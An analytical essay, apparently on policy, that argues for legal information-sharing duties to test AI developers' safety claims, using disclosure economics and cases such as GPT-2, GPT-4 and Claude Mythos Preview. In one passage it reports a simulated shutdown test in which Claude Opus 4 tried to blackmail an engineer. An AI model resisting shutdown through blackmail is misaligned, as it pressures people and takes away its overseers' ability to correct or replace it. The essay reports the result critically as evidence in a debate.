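# Information-Sharing Duties as a Check on the Safety Claims of AI Developers and Governments

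## Safety claims and the motives they can conceal

A safety claim is a statement about the risk of an AI system that someone offers as a reason for a decision. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. They often make safety claims to justify releasing a model, holding it back, limiting who may use it, or keeping secret how they built it. Governments make them to justify restricting AI systems or hurrying to build them. Many of these decisions also bring the company money or give the country an advantage over its rivals, so an outsider who hears only the claim cannot tell how much safety influenced the decision. Sometimes the claim is a pretext, meaning a stated reason that did not drive the decision.

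One possible check is an information duty, a binding requirement to give specified information to the public, a regulator or another named recipient. A company that cites a danger, or the lack of one, would have to share its evidence. Others could then weigh the benefits and drawbacks for themselves.

### What developers know that outsiders do not

A developer can study a model for months before anyone else touches it. Its staff see the training data, the tests that went badly and the versions without safeguards. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter about what outsiders could not see. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, they wrote that the companies held substantial non-public information about what their systems could do, how well the protective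 measures worked and how likely different kinds of harm were. At the time the companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Confidentiality agreements stopped staff from disclosing it themselves. Whistleblower law gave them little protection because it covers people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks involved nothing illegal.

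Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one side of a dealing knows things the other side needs and cannot easily find out. The asymmetry is unusually large in AI. Outsiders cannot test a company's warning about a model it has not released, and a good record with last year's model is weak evidence about a much stronger one. Lawmakers have the same problem. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that they must rely on the industry's own experts when they write rules, so the companies can influence who bears the cost.

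OpenAI's reply to the letter is typical of what outsiders get instead of evidence. A spokesperson called its systems the "most capable and safest" and said that 92% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, used its tools and would not do so if the models were unsafe. But a retailer that buys a chatbot learns whether it answers customers well, and is in no position to find out whether the same model could help someone build a weapon.

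### Assurance, danger and leadership claims

An assurance claim holds that a system is safe enough to build, use or release. When OpenAI began selling GPT-4 in March 2023, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, acknowledged that the model was flawed, but the company felt that its safeguards, terms of use and monitoring made it "appropriate to proceed", as Kahn (2023) reported in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*. The interests behind such a claim are sales and investment. A company that spends more on safety ships later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for the next model's computing power, according to Thomas (2026) in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*.

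A danger claim is a claim that a system, a rival or a piece of information is too dangerous to leave unrestricted. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said that leading American models had become dangerous and needed regulation and independent tests before release. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, lists what the two companies stood to gain: public favor before the US midterm elections, a cautious image when they needed capital ahead of their stock-market listings, and a say in the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, added that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as deaths from military AI. Developers can also use danger claims to justify keeping a design secret, which prevents competitors from copying it.

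A leadership claim is an argument that a particular company or country must stay ahead because it is more careful than its rivals. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* quotes Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Such a claim can attract investors and help justify moving fast. It can also serve national advantage. When OpenAI answered the 2024 letter, its spokesperson defended confidentiality partly by pointing to countries that want to overtake the United States in AI.

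Leadership claims are the hardest of the three to support, because the danger must be real, the speaker must be more careful than its rivals, and staying ahead must reduce the danger instead of speeding up the race. People can accept the first condition and reject the other two. In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's stock-market listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, joined a statement against the company. In the center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the signatories object that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first".

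### Whether a claim is true and whether the speaker would make it anyway

Critics of AI developers often confuse whether a safety claim is true with whether the developer would make it even if it were false. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, judges the truth of Anthropic's warnings by its motives. Wilcox lists the company's commercial reasons to want tighter rules, including the threat that freely downloadable models pose to its business, and treats its warnings as science fiction. The column also cites, as a sign of hypocrisy, a simulated shutdown test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs, but that result supports the warnings if it is relevant to them at all.

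A little probability theory shows how much a motive can do. Let D stand for "the model is dangerous" and W for "the developer warns that it is". Bayes' rule gives

odds of D after the warning = odds of D before it × P(W | D) / P(W | not D).

Suppose the company would issue the warning with probability 0.9 whether or not the danger were real. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the warning should not change listeners' beliefs. Now suppose a false warning would harm the company enough that it would issue one with probability only 0.3, while still warning of a real danger with probability 0.9. The ratio is then 3, and a listener who began with a 10% belief in the danger should move to 25%. A selfish motive can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence, but it cannot make the warning evidence of safety unless the company is more likely to warn when there is no danger. If the warning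 is worthless, other evidence has to settle whether the danger is real.

A safety claim can be true and still be a pretext if the danger it cites played no part in the company's decision. When Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but that in this case the caution was probably warranted. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes his comment.

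### GPT-2 and GPT-4

The argument over motives goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). The company released a much smaller version but withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared the model could be used for misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing. It was not sure the decision was right, and it acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model. But it expected the delay to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the problem.

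In May 2019 OpenAI began what it called a staged release. It published a version with 345 million parameters, reasoning that many others could already train a similar model, and gave larger versions to selected partners. The full model followed in November. By then Cornell researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish the full version. A center at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda, but OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

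Some researchers called the episode a wise precaution and others a publicity stunt. MIT Technology Review reported the view that successful replications had made the withholding pointless. The outcome is evidence that the danger was smaller than claimed, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI was sincere, since an honest forecaster can also overestimate a danger. More notably, OpenAI had published its reasons and later some measurements, which gave its critics something specific to attack. They could say that the model was easy to copy, which OpenAI had already admitted.

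Four years later the company offered far less. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" in one sentence as reasons for omitting the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. Readers couldn't tell from the report which reason weighed more. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn that the secrecy was primarily about competition, and that safety would become an important reason as models grew more capable. In an interview with The Verge, excerpted on downes.ca, he said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". The safety reason may have been sincere, but it seems likely that OpenAI would have withheld the details in 2023 even if it had seen no danger in them.

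### Bootleggers and Baptists

Mixed motives of this sort are much older than AI. The standard account is *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. When Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, he expected companies to oppose costly rules, but he found that some were afraid of losing them. He named his explanation after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they have no legal competition that day. Politicians can then benefit the bootleggers while citing the Baptists' reasons.

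Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023 fits the pattern well enough. He asked for an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license, and Microsoft's president soon backed the idea. Brookings, a Washington research institute, objected that a license is inherently anti-competitive. Yandle himself made the comparison in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, arguing that a government-sheltered market could reward the company that helps write the standards. He left open whether Altman was sincere, writing that the appeal "may well be altruistic—who can know?"

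That agnosticism is right, but it limits what the theory can show. Yandle explains why some rules attract support and last, not whether they are justified. Drink does real harm whether or not bootleggers profit from the Sunday laws. The R Street Institute's argument has the same limit. The institute accepts that many safety advocates are sincere, argues that rules made in their name will burden small firms more than large ones, and concludes that private arrangements such as insurance may govern AI better than the state. It makes the case for capture, the steering of regulation by the industry it is meant to control, "regardless of the actual magnitude" of the risks. But whether a rule that favors large firms is justified depends on that magnitude. Such a rule isn't worth the lost competition if the risk is small, but it may be if the risk is catastrophic.

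Yandle also hints at remedies in his article. He lists new information among the things that can upset a rule of this kind, since it might show voters and consumers that they gain less from the rule than they pay for it.

### How industry influence appears in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to map capture in AI policy systematically. They drew on earlier research and months of expert discussion to list 27 mechanisms in five categories, ranging from lobbying and political donations to the funding of research and retaliation against whistleblowers. They then read 100 news articles and marked each mechanism they found. Twenty-five came from a set that researchers had collected in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025, sampled from a search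 that initially returned more than 24,000 results.

They found 249 instances. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, and evasion of existing law. In 49 articles, they also found a narrative that served to justify the influence. The most common was "Regulation stifles innovation", which appeared in 16% of all articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15%. Appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness were also frequent.

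These figures need careful handling because the two people who coded each article often disagreed at first. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and none of the same ones for 35, then settled the differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues do not claim that any mechanism changed a law, and their counts measure what journalists reported, mostly at a single news agency. They group the narratives into eleven types, none of which is a warning that AI is dangerous. Most are arguments for fewer or later rules. The closest to a safety claim is the national-interest narrative about falling behind in a race, which resembles a leadership claim. The study is therefore good evidence that the industry works to influence policy, but it does little to show that the industry usually uses claims of danger as a pretext. However, the sample ends in March 2025, well before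 the chief executives' warnings of September 2026.

### The case that the warnings are sincere

Astral Codex Ten, a widely read blog, argues at length that the corporate-plot theories are plainly false. It notes that people with no AI product to sell are also worried. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Among insiders, Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it. The blog also notes that some company leaders voiced these fears before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was debating the dangers of superhuman AI in 2013, while working outside the technology industry. Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival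 in early 2015.

The dates are strong evidence that the leaders did not invent their fears to sell a product, and the independent researchers give some reason to think the fears are well founded. But neither point establishes the motive for a particular decision. Altman could have been sincere in 2015, and OpenAI could still have kept GPT-4's design secret mainly for commercial reasons. People who say they are not worried can also have commercial motives. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who says this, runs an AI company too.

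Cost is a better test of sincerity than biography, because a company is unlikely to pay much for a claim it does not believe. The record on this test is mixed. OpenAI's spokesperson answered the skeptics in September 2026 by noting that the company had paused training of its most advanced models. The pause could be expensive, depending on how long it lasts and what the company had been about to train, but outsiders rely on OpenAI for both facts. Anthropic gave up a safety guarantee for new models. According to Thomas, it explained that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Because real precautions can lose customers to competitors, every developer has a reason to offer statements about precautions instead, which cost little.

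### The four parts of an information duty

An information duty specifies who owes the information, to whom, about what and when, while a promise can leave nearly all of this open. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said that it planned to give "further technical details" to "additional third parties", who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. OpenAI would choose the recipients and the details, set no date, and was not obliged to follow through. A duty might instead require every developer above a certain size that decides to withhold a model to give a named regulator its test results and its reasons within a fixed number of days of the decision.

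An information-sharing duty can fail if lawmakers get any part of it wrong. The public cannot safely receive instructions for an attack, though a regulator perhaps can. Evidence that arrives after a release comes too late to affect it. A duty that begins only when a company releases a model would miss danger claims like the one about GPT-2, where the disputed decision was to withhold the model. Even a well-drafted duty mainly helps establish whether a claim is true. To reveal the motive, it would have to cover records of how the company made its decision, including any other reasons its executives discussed.

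## What disclosure and silence reveal about a claim

A duty to share evidence is worth imposing only if outsiders learn more from it than from what developers already choose to publish. Economists have studied this question formally since around 1980, mostly for sellers and buyers. Their answers depend heavily on whether the recipient can check the information.

### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. OpenAI's reply to the 2024 open letter, that its systems were the most capable and safest, is close to cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a listener can learn from such a statement when the listener knows that the speaker has its own interests. In the paper's model, a sender who knows a fact sends a message to a receiver, who then takes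 an action that affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender cannot credibly report the exact fact, and can at best report which of several ranges it falls in.

Suppose the danger of a new model lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a regulator wants the strictness of restrictions to match the danger. The developer knows the danger and wants restrictions that are looser by 0.1. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would understate each one by 0.1, and if the regulator corrected for that, the developer would understate by more. The developer can still credibly report a range. It says "low" if the danger is below 0.7 and "high" if it is above, and the regulator responds with the average of each range, 0.35 or 0.85. A developer whose model is exactly at 0.7 wants restrictions of 0.6, which is equally far from both responses, so no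 developer on either side of the line gains by lying. However, "low" covers seven-tenths of all cases. If the developer wants restrictions looser by 0.25, the line moves to 1, so every developer says "low" and the regulator learns nothing.

Sobel and Crawford showed that, under certain assumptions, messages tell the receiver more when the two sides' preferences are more alike. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything if their interests are identical, but the receiver learns nothing from talk if their interests are exactly opposed. Developers and the public are somewhere in between. Nobody who runs an AI company wants a catastrophe, so an urgent warning from one deserves some attention even without proof. Developers' interests diverge more from the public's over whether a model is ready to sell this month, so an assurance of readiness without proof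 should count for very little.

### How silence becomes evidence

Silence becomes informative if the speaker can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes this case and cheap talk as the two ends of a continuum. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the no-lying case with a seller of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may label the box or leave it blank but may not write anything false. A rational buyer who sees a blank box concludes that it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six.

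Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never leave the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full data would. The buyer's opinion is therefore never too low, and since a rational buyer's opinions are right on average, they cannot be too high either. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism": buyers assume that a salesman withholds information only if it is very unfavorable, and the salesman's best response is to disclose it all. In this process, usually called unraveling, listeners treat silence as bad news, so nearly everyone with checkable evidence discloses it.

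An assurance claim can unravel in the same way. Suppose many developers have each tested a model and found a risk level from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest), with all five levels equally common. Each developer says its model is safe enough to sell, and customers pay more for models they believe to be safer. A developer can publish its test result or keep it secret, but cannot alter it.

If every developer stays silent, customers assume each one is at the average risk level, which is 3. Developers at levels 1 and 2 are safer than that, so they publish. The silent developers are now at levels 3, 4 and 5, so customers assume the new average of 4, and a developer at level 3 gains by publishing. That leaves levels 4 and 5, with an average of 4.5, so developers at level 4 publish too. Only developers at level 5 stay silent, and customers infer their level from their silence.

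### Why silence means the opposite behind a danger claim

A developer that makes a danger claim wants listeners to believe the risk is high. With the same five levels, the developers that gain by publishing are now those with the most alarming results, so the process runs in reverse.

| Round | Still silent behind an assurance claim | Average risk of the silent | Still silent behind a danger claim | Average risk of the silent |
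|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4, 5 | 4.5 | 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Withholding the evidence for a claim that a model is safe suggests danger, but withholding it for a claim that a model is dangerous suggests that the evidence is weak, since a company with strong proof would usually want to show it. People often assume the opposite in the second case and take a company's secrecy about a frightening model as a sign of how frightening it must be.

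Whether a result supports a developer's case can even depend on timing. The small gap in credibility between the full GPT-2 and the next smaller version supported OpenAI's decision to publish the full model in November 2019. The same finding would have weakened its case for withholding the model that February.

The inference is less reliable for danger claims, because strong evidence of a danger can itself be dangerous. A developer whose model has designed a pathogen, for example, cannot safely publish the design as proof. The companies with the strongest evidence may therefore have the most reason to withhold it from the public. That reason is much weaker when the evidence would go only to a regulator or a few cleared experts. If a developer won't show it even to them, it is again reasonable to doubt the claim.

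To interpret silence, listeners must also know what the speaker wants them to believe. A developer preparing to sell shares may want investors to think its model is extraordinarily powerful and customers to think it is harmless. If it withholds a test of the model's hacking ability, outsiders can't tell whether the result would have disappointed investors or customers. Leadership claims always have this problem because they rest on both the danger and the speaker's greater care. Missing evidence on the danger suggests that it is smaller than claimed, while missing evidence on the speaker's own precautions suggests that they are weaker than claimed.

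### How far a disclosure should change a listener's mind

Real listeners seldom reach the certainty of these models, so it helps to put the inference in probabilities. Suppose a listener gives a 50% chance that a danger claim is sincere, meaning that the danger really drove the decision. Sincere actors will usually have looked at evidence before they decided. Let them disclose good evidence 90% of the time, and let insincere actors do so 30% of the time. After a disclosure, Bayes' rule gives

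P(sincere | disclosure) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%.

The same numbers can be used to interpret a failure to disclose. Sincere actors fail to produce good evidence 10% of the time and insincere ones 70% of the time, so the probability that the speaker is sincere falls from 50% to 0.05 / 0.40, or 12.5%. This is a larger change than the one after a disclosure.

If anyone can easily fake the evidence, so that insincere actors also disclose 90% of the time, the two terms in the denominator become equal and belief stays at 50%. If faking is possible but difficult, and insincere actors disclose 60% of the time, belief rises only to 60%. A disclosure is therefore stronger evidence when it is harder to produce the same document without the facts behind it, which is why a duty to disclose needs audits and penalties.

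A legal duty also changes this calculation. When everyone must disclose, listeners can learn only from the content of the evidence, no longer from the fact that a company disclosed it. Whether they lose anything depends on why the insincere actors disclosed less. If those actors rarely had good evidence, listeners lose nothing, because good evidence will still turn up three times as often among the sincere, and the poor evidence will be visible as well. If they had equally good evidence but withheld it for commercial reasons, the old gap reflected willingness to share, and the duty removes it. Listeners would then learn more about the danger and less about the motive. That is probably better for deciding how to regulate the model, since a claim with only a 12.5% chance of being sincere can still be true.

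### Why developers can still stay silent

Grossman distinguishes laws that require disclosure from laws against lying. In his model, a law against lying is enough, because sellers then reveal everything voluntarily. If AI developers were like his apple seller, an information duty would add almost nothing, so the case for such a duty depends on how much they differ from that seller.

They differ most obviously in how much disclosure hurts them. Test results can reveal to competitors how a company built its model and give plaintiffs material for lawsuits. But a small harm isn't enough to explain silence. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that such harm rules out full unraveling only if, for some companies, disclosing would be worse than letting everyone assume the worst about them. Suppose publishing hurts a developer in the five-level example as much as seeming 1.2 levels riskier. The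 developer at level 1 still publishes, which raises the average of the silent to 3.5, so the one at level 2 publishes too. The average then becomes 4. For the developer at level 3, publishing would be as bad as seeming to be at level 4.2, so it stays silent along with those at levels 4 and 5, and customers can't distinguish its middling model from the most dangerous one.

A duty to disclose overrides the developer's decision in such a case, but the drawbacks of disclosure remain. Lawmakers can reduce them by requiring developers to send the evidence to a regulator instead of the public, but then everyone else has to trust the regulator.

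Another obstacle is that listeners may not infer bad news from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game in which a sender could reveal or withhold information that a receiver lacked. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, although theory predicts full disclosure. They did so because they expected receivers to be too trusting, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about withheld information, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses.

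The qualification about feedback makes the result more worrying for AI. A diner who trusts a restaurant that discloses nothing may get ill and learn to be more careful. Someone who trusts a silent developer about a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster will nearly always see nothing go wrong, whether or not the trust was justified. People therefore get little practice at being skeptical about the risks that matter most. A legal duty to disclose addresses this failure better than any of the others, because readers see the bad result itself instead of having to infer it from silence.

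A duty to share information is much less useful when nobody can check the evidence. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who would need to give a patient years of medical training to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers. The doctor could instead say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world," but the patient can't verify that. A developer's argument that its training method has made a model trustworthy may be just as hard for outsiders to assess. If the law forces the company to publish the argument, the public gets a longer claim that it still can't verify, unless someone competent can test it.

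Grossman suggests a substitute for some of these cases. Buyers can't easily judge how well a manufacturer built a car, but anyone can see whether it breaks down. A seller who knows the car is good can guarantee against breakdowns, and buyers will suspect a seller who offers less than a full warranty. A developer could similarly promise to pay for specified harms that its model causes, and customers could learn something from a refusal even if they understood none of the technical evidence. This could work for leaked data or faulty code, but it would work poorly for catastrophic risks because no company could pay for a catastrophe.

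### Evidence that may not exist

Unraveling also requires listeners to know that the speaker has the evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, when releasing it would move the share price but not the company's future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a product test that is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces a good result but not a bad one, and buyers can't tell bad results from inconclusive ones.

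A developer's silence reveals less when some developers have no test results. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, and developers publish every reassuring result. If every developer tests its models, a silent developer's model is certainly dangerous. If 20% never obtain a result, that probability falls to 83%. If 60% never obtain one, it falls to 62.5%, not far above the 50% a listener would assume without any information. A developer with a bad result therefore benefits when other companies don't test, and benefits even more if outsiders believe it didn't test either.

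A company can avoid having anything to disclose about a risk by not investigating it. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, by Ezell and Bucknall, draws on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to describe four practices by which a company can keep others from understanding a risk. The company can influence what research people do and how they do it (information generation), and control who sees the results, inside the company as well as outside (visibility). It can also shape how people interpret the evidence and whether they trust it (perceived credibility), and it can avoid acknowledgment by never fully recognizing the risk.

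A simple duty to hand over test results mainly exposes existing results, which the company has already influenced. A developer that doesn't want to find a dangerous ability could skip the relevant test, give the testers two days instead of two months, or test only the version with safeguards switched on. It could then say truthfully that it had found no evidence of danger. OpenAI's 2019 statement that it had seen no strong evidence of people misusing GPT-2 was only as informative as its search for misuse was thorough. Ezell and Bucknall write about companies that hide risks, but a company that claims a model is dangerous can also influence the research, by choosing the experiments most likely to make the model behave alarmingly.

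A poorly designed disclosure duty could discourage developers from testing their models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that public, independently verified information about safety practices would protect careful developers from lawsuits and leave those with suspect practices the most exposed. This gives careful developers a good reason to support disclosure, but it also gives a developer with doubts about its own model a reason not to run the test that would confirm them, since the law cannot make it disclose a result it never obtained.

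Ezell and Bucknall list seven kinds of remedy, and the most direct answer to this problem is to require companies to run experiments. Moving risk assessments outside the company also helps, because the developer then no longer decides alone what gets studied. Limits on confidentiality and protection for people who report risks affect what outsiders can see, while better scientific oversight could address both how studies are done and how far others should trust them. Changes to liability and immunity rules and wider legal privileges are harder to judge. A privilege that kept internal safety studies out of court might encourage a company to investigate frankly, but it could also keep the findings from the people at risk. Lawmakers who want both candor and publicity will have to decide who can see a study and what they may do with it.

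Even a duty to share records of a decision can fail if the decision-makers avoid acknowledging evidence of risk. A company may have alarming test results in one file and a release decision in another, with no document connecting them. Outsiders who saw both files still would not know whether any of the decision-makers had read the results.

### What people do with partial evidence

Even an honest developer cannot tell the public everything, which lets a selective developer report only its best results. In a second version of the sales model, Milgrom assumes that the buyer can absorb only some of the salesman's data. The salesman then reports the most favorable items. If a developer has run 20 safety tests and readers can take in three, it will present the three that look best. A careful reader will assume that the other 17 results were no better than the worst of those three. This reader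 isn't deceived, but cannot tell whether the other results were slightly worse or disastrous.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) measured how people use incomplete information about AI systems. The 330 participants, recruited online, each made ten decisions on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. In each round they could decide alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned money for a correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. The pool of systems changed after every round, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

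The researchers varied the number of bad systems in a pool of ten (three, six or nine) and what participants could see. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others, under partial disclosure, saw an accuracy score that was useful but imperfect, because a third of the bad systems also scored well. Seven of the eight high scorers were good when the pool had three bad systems, but one of four was good when it had nine. Each of these six combinations had 50 participants. A seventh group of 30 had nine bad systems and full disclosure, which added a data quality score that exposed every bad system.

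Partial disclosure led participants to choose better AI systems whether the pool contained three, six or nine bad ones, but it did not change how often they used a system. With three bad systems, participants given partial disclosure earned 36.4 more coins per task than those who saw only names, which is about 1.2 extra correct answers out of ten. With six, they earned 23.8 more. With nine, they earned 8 more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Participants who saw only names got feedback after every decision, but their estimates of how many systems were bad did not improve significantly over time. They overestimated the number when it was low and underestimated it when it was high.

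Under full disclosure, participants could identify a good system with certainty but still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. They earned 147 fewer coins on average, roughly a fifth less than if they had always delegated. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons. They conclude that light but enforceable disclosure rules may work better than complex, fully detailed reporting.

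Their data give that conclusion only weak support. They tested partial and full disclosure side by side only in the pool with nine bad systems. In that pool, full disclosure raised earnings by 91.4 coins per task, while partial disclosure raised them by 8. Partial disclosure did about as well as full disclosure only in a comparison between pools, one with three bad systems and the other with nine. The better lesson may be that an incomplete score works well when most products are sound but fails when most are not, which is when people need it most.

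The experiment also tested only the people receiving the information. The researchers assigned the scores, all of them accurate, and no seller chose what to reveal or could cheat. A mistake cost a participant a few pennies. A government deciding whether to allow a model's release has more expertise and far more at stake, but the developers it deals with choose their own tests and know which results will help them.

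## The information needed to weigh a claimed danger

When developers choose their own tests, they can leave gaps in the evidence. Outsiders will notice a gap only if they know what a complete case for a decision contains. For a claim that a model is dangerous, it contains the information needed for a simple calculation of whether restricting the model does more good than harm.

### When a restriction pays

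Suppose a developer is deciding whether to restrict a model that could help criminals. Let p₀ be the yearly chance of the feared harm if it releases the model, p₁ the chance if it restricts the model, and H the size of the harm in dollars. The restriction pays when

(p₀ − p₁) × H > costs of the restriction + forgone benefits.

In an invented example, the harm is a $10 billion loss from a cyberattack. Restricting the model cuts the yearly chance of that loss from 3% to 1%, which is worth 0.02 × $10 billion, or $200 million a year. The people who lose access would have gained $120 million a year from the model, and the restriction has no other costs. Its net benefit is therefore $80 million a year.

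Now suppose comparable models reach attackers anyway. The restriction then cuts the chance only from 3% to 2.5%, which is worth $50 million, so it does $70 million more harm than good each year. To break even, it would have to lower the chance by 1.2 percentage points. The model is equally capable in both cases, but its marginal risk differs. Marginal risk is the risk a decision adds beyond what would exist anyway, for instance from comparable systems already available. A company can therefore prove that its model can break into computers without showing that withholding it helps.

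The formula is crude because it ignores who bears the loss and treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $100 million, although most people would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe. But people who disagree about how much weight to give catastrophes, or who bears the loss, still need the same facts.

| What outsiders need | Why they need it |
|---|---|
| The harm in question | It sets H and determines which tests are relevant |
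| Test results beside a control or baseline | They show what the model adds to older models, existing tools or an unaided person |
| Error rates and denominators | They separate a typical result from a lucky or selected one |
| How well safeguards work | A protected model may be much less risky than the same model without protections |
| Marginal risk | Attackers may be able to do as much without this model |
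| Forgone benefits | They are the main cost of most restrictions |
| Milder alternatives | A restriction can beat full release and still be worse than something in between |
| Who gains from the decision | It leaves the sum unchanged but shows how closely to check the other entries |

A restriction can pass the test without being the best choice, so milder alternatives are easy to forget. In the first version of the example, suppose the developer could instead release the model with safeguards that cut the chance of the loss to 1.4% and cost users $20 million. The net benefit would be $160 million minus $20 million, or $140 million, compared with $80 million for the full restriction.

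### What Anthropic published about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restriction of its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a good case to check against this list, because the company published a great deal and outsiders kept examining it. Anthropic wrote in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally. Through the Project Glasswing program, it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and promised a public report within 90 days.

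The feared harm was that attackers could use such a model against the software that runs banks, hospitals and power grids. Anthropic put the cost of all cybercrime at around $500 billion a year, while admitting that this is hard to estimate. That figure indicates the scale of the problem, but not how much one more model would add to it.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic also gave a baseline by comparing the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. On known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit, a program that turns a flaw into an attack, only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In a separate test on about a thousand open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs and Opus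 4.6 of none. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

The company withheld most of the rest because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published digital fingerprints of the hidden reports so that outsiders could later check that nobody had altered them. Withholding details is reasonable in this case, though it rarely is for claims of danger. But the company also did not give a false-alarm rate, which it could have published without helping attackers.

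### False alarms and denominators

Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of severe flaws rested on a small checked sample. Human contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* emphasized the small sample. In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, notes that Anthropic gave neither a comparison with existing automated security tools nor a false-positive rate. A false-positive rate would show how often the model reported flaws that weren't there. Khlaaf adds that the restriction itself kept experts from validating the claims. Another commentator quoted in the same piece thought the claims were substantial.

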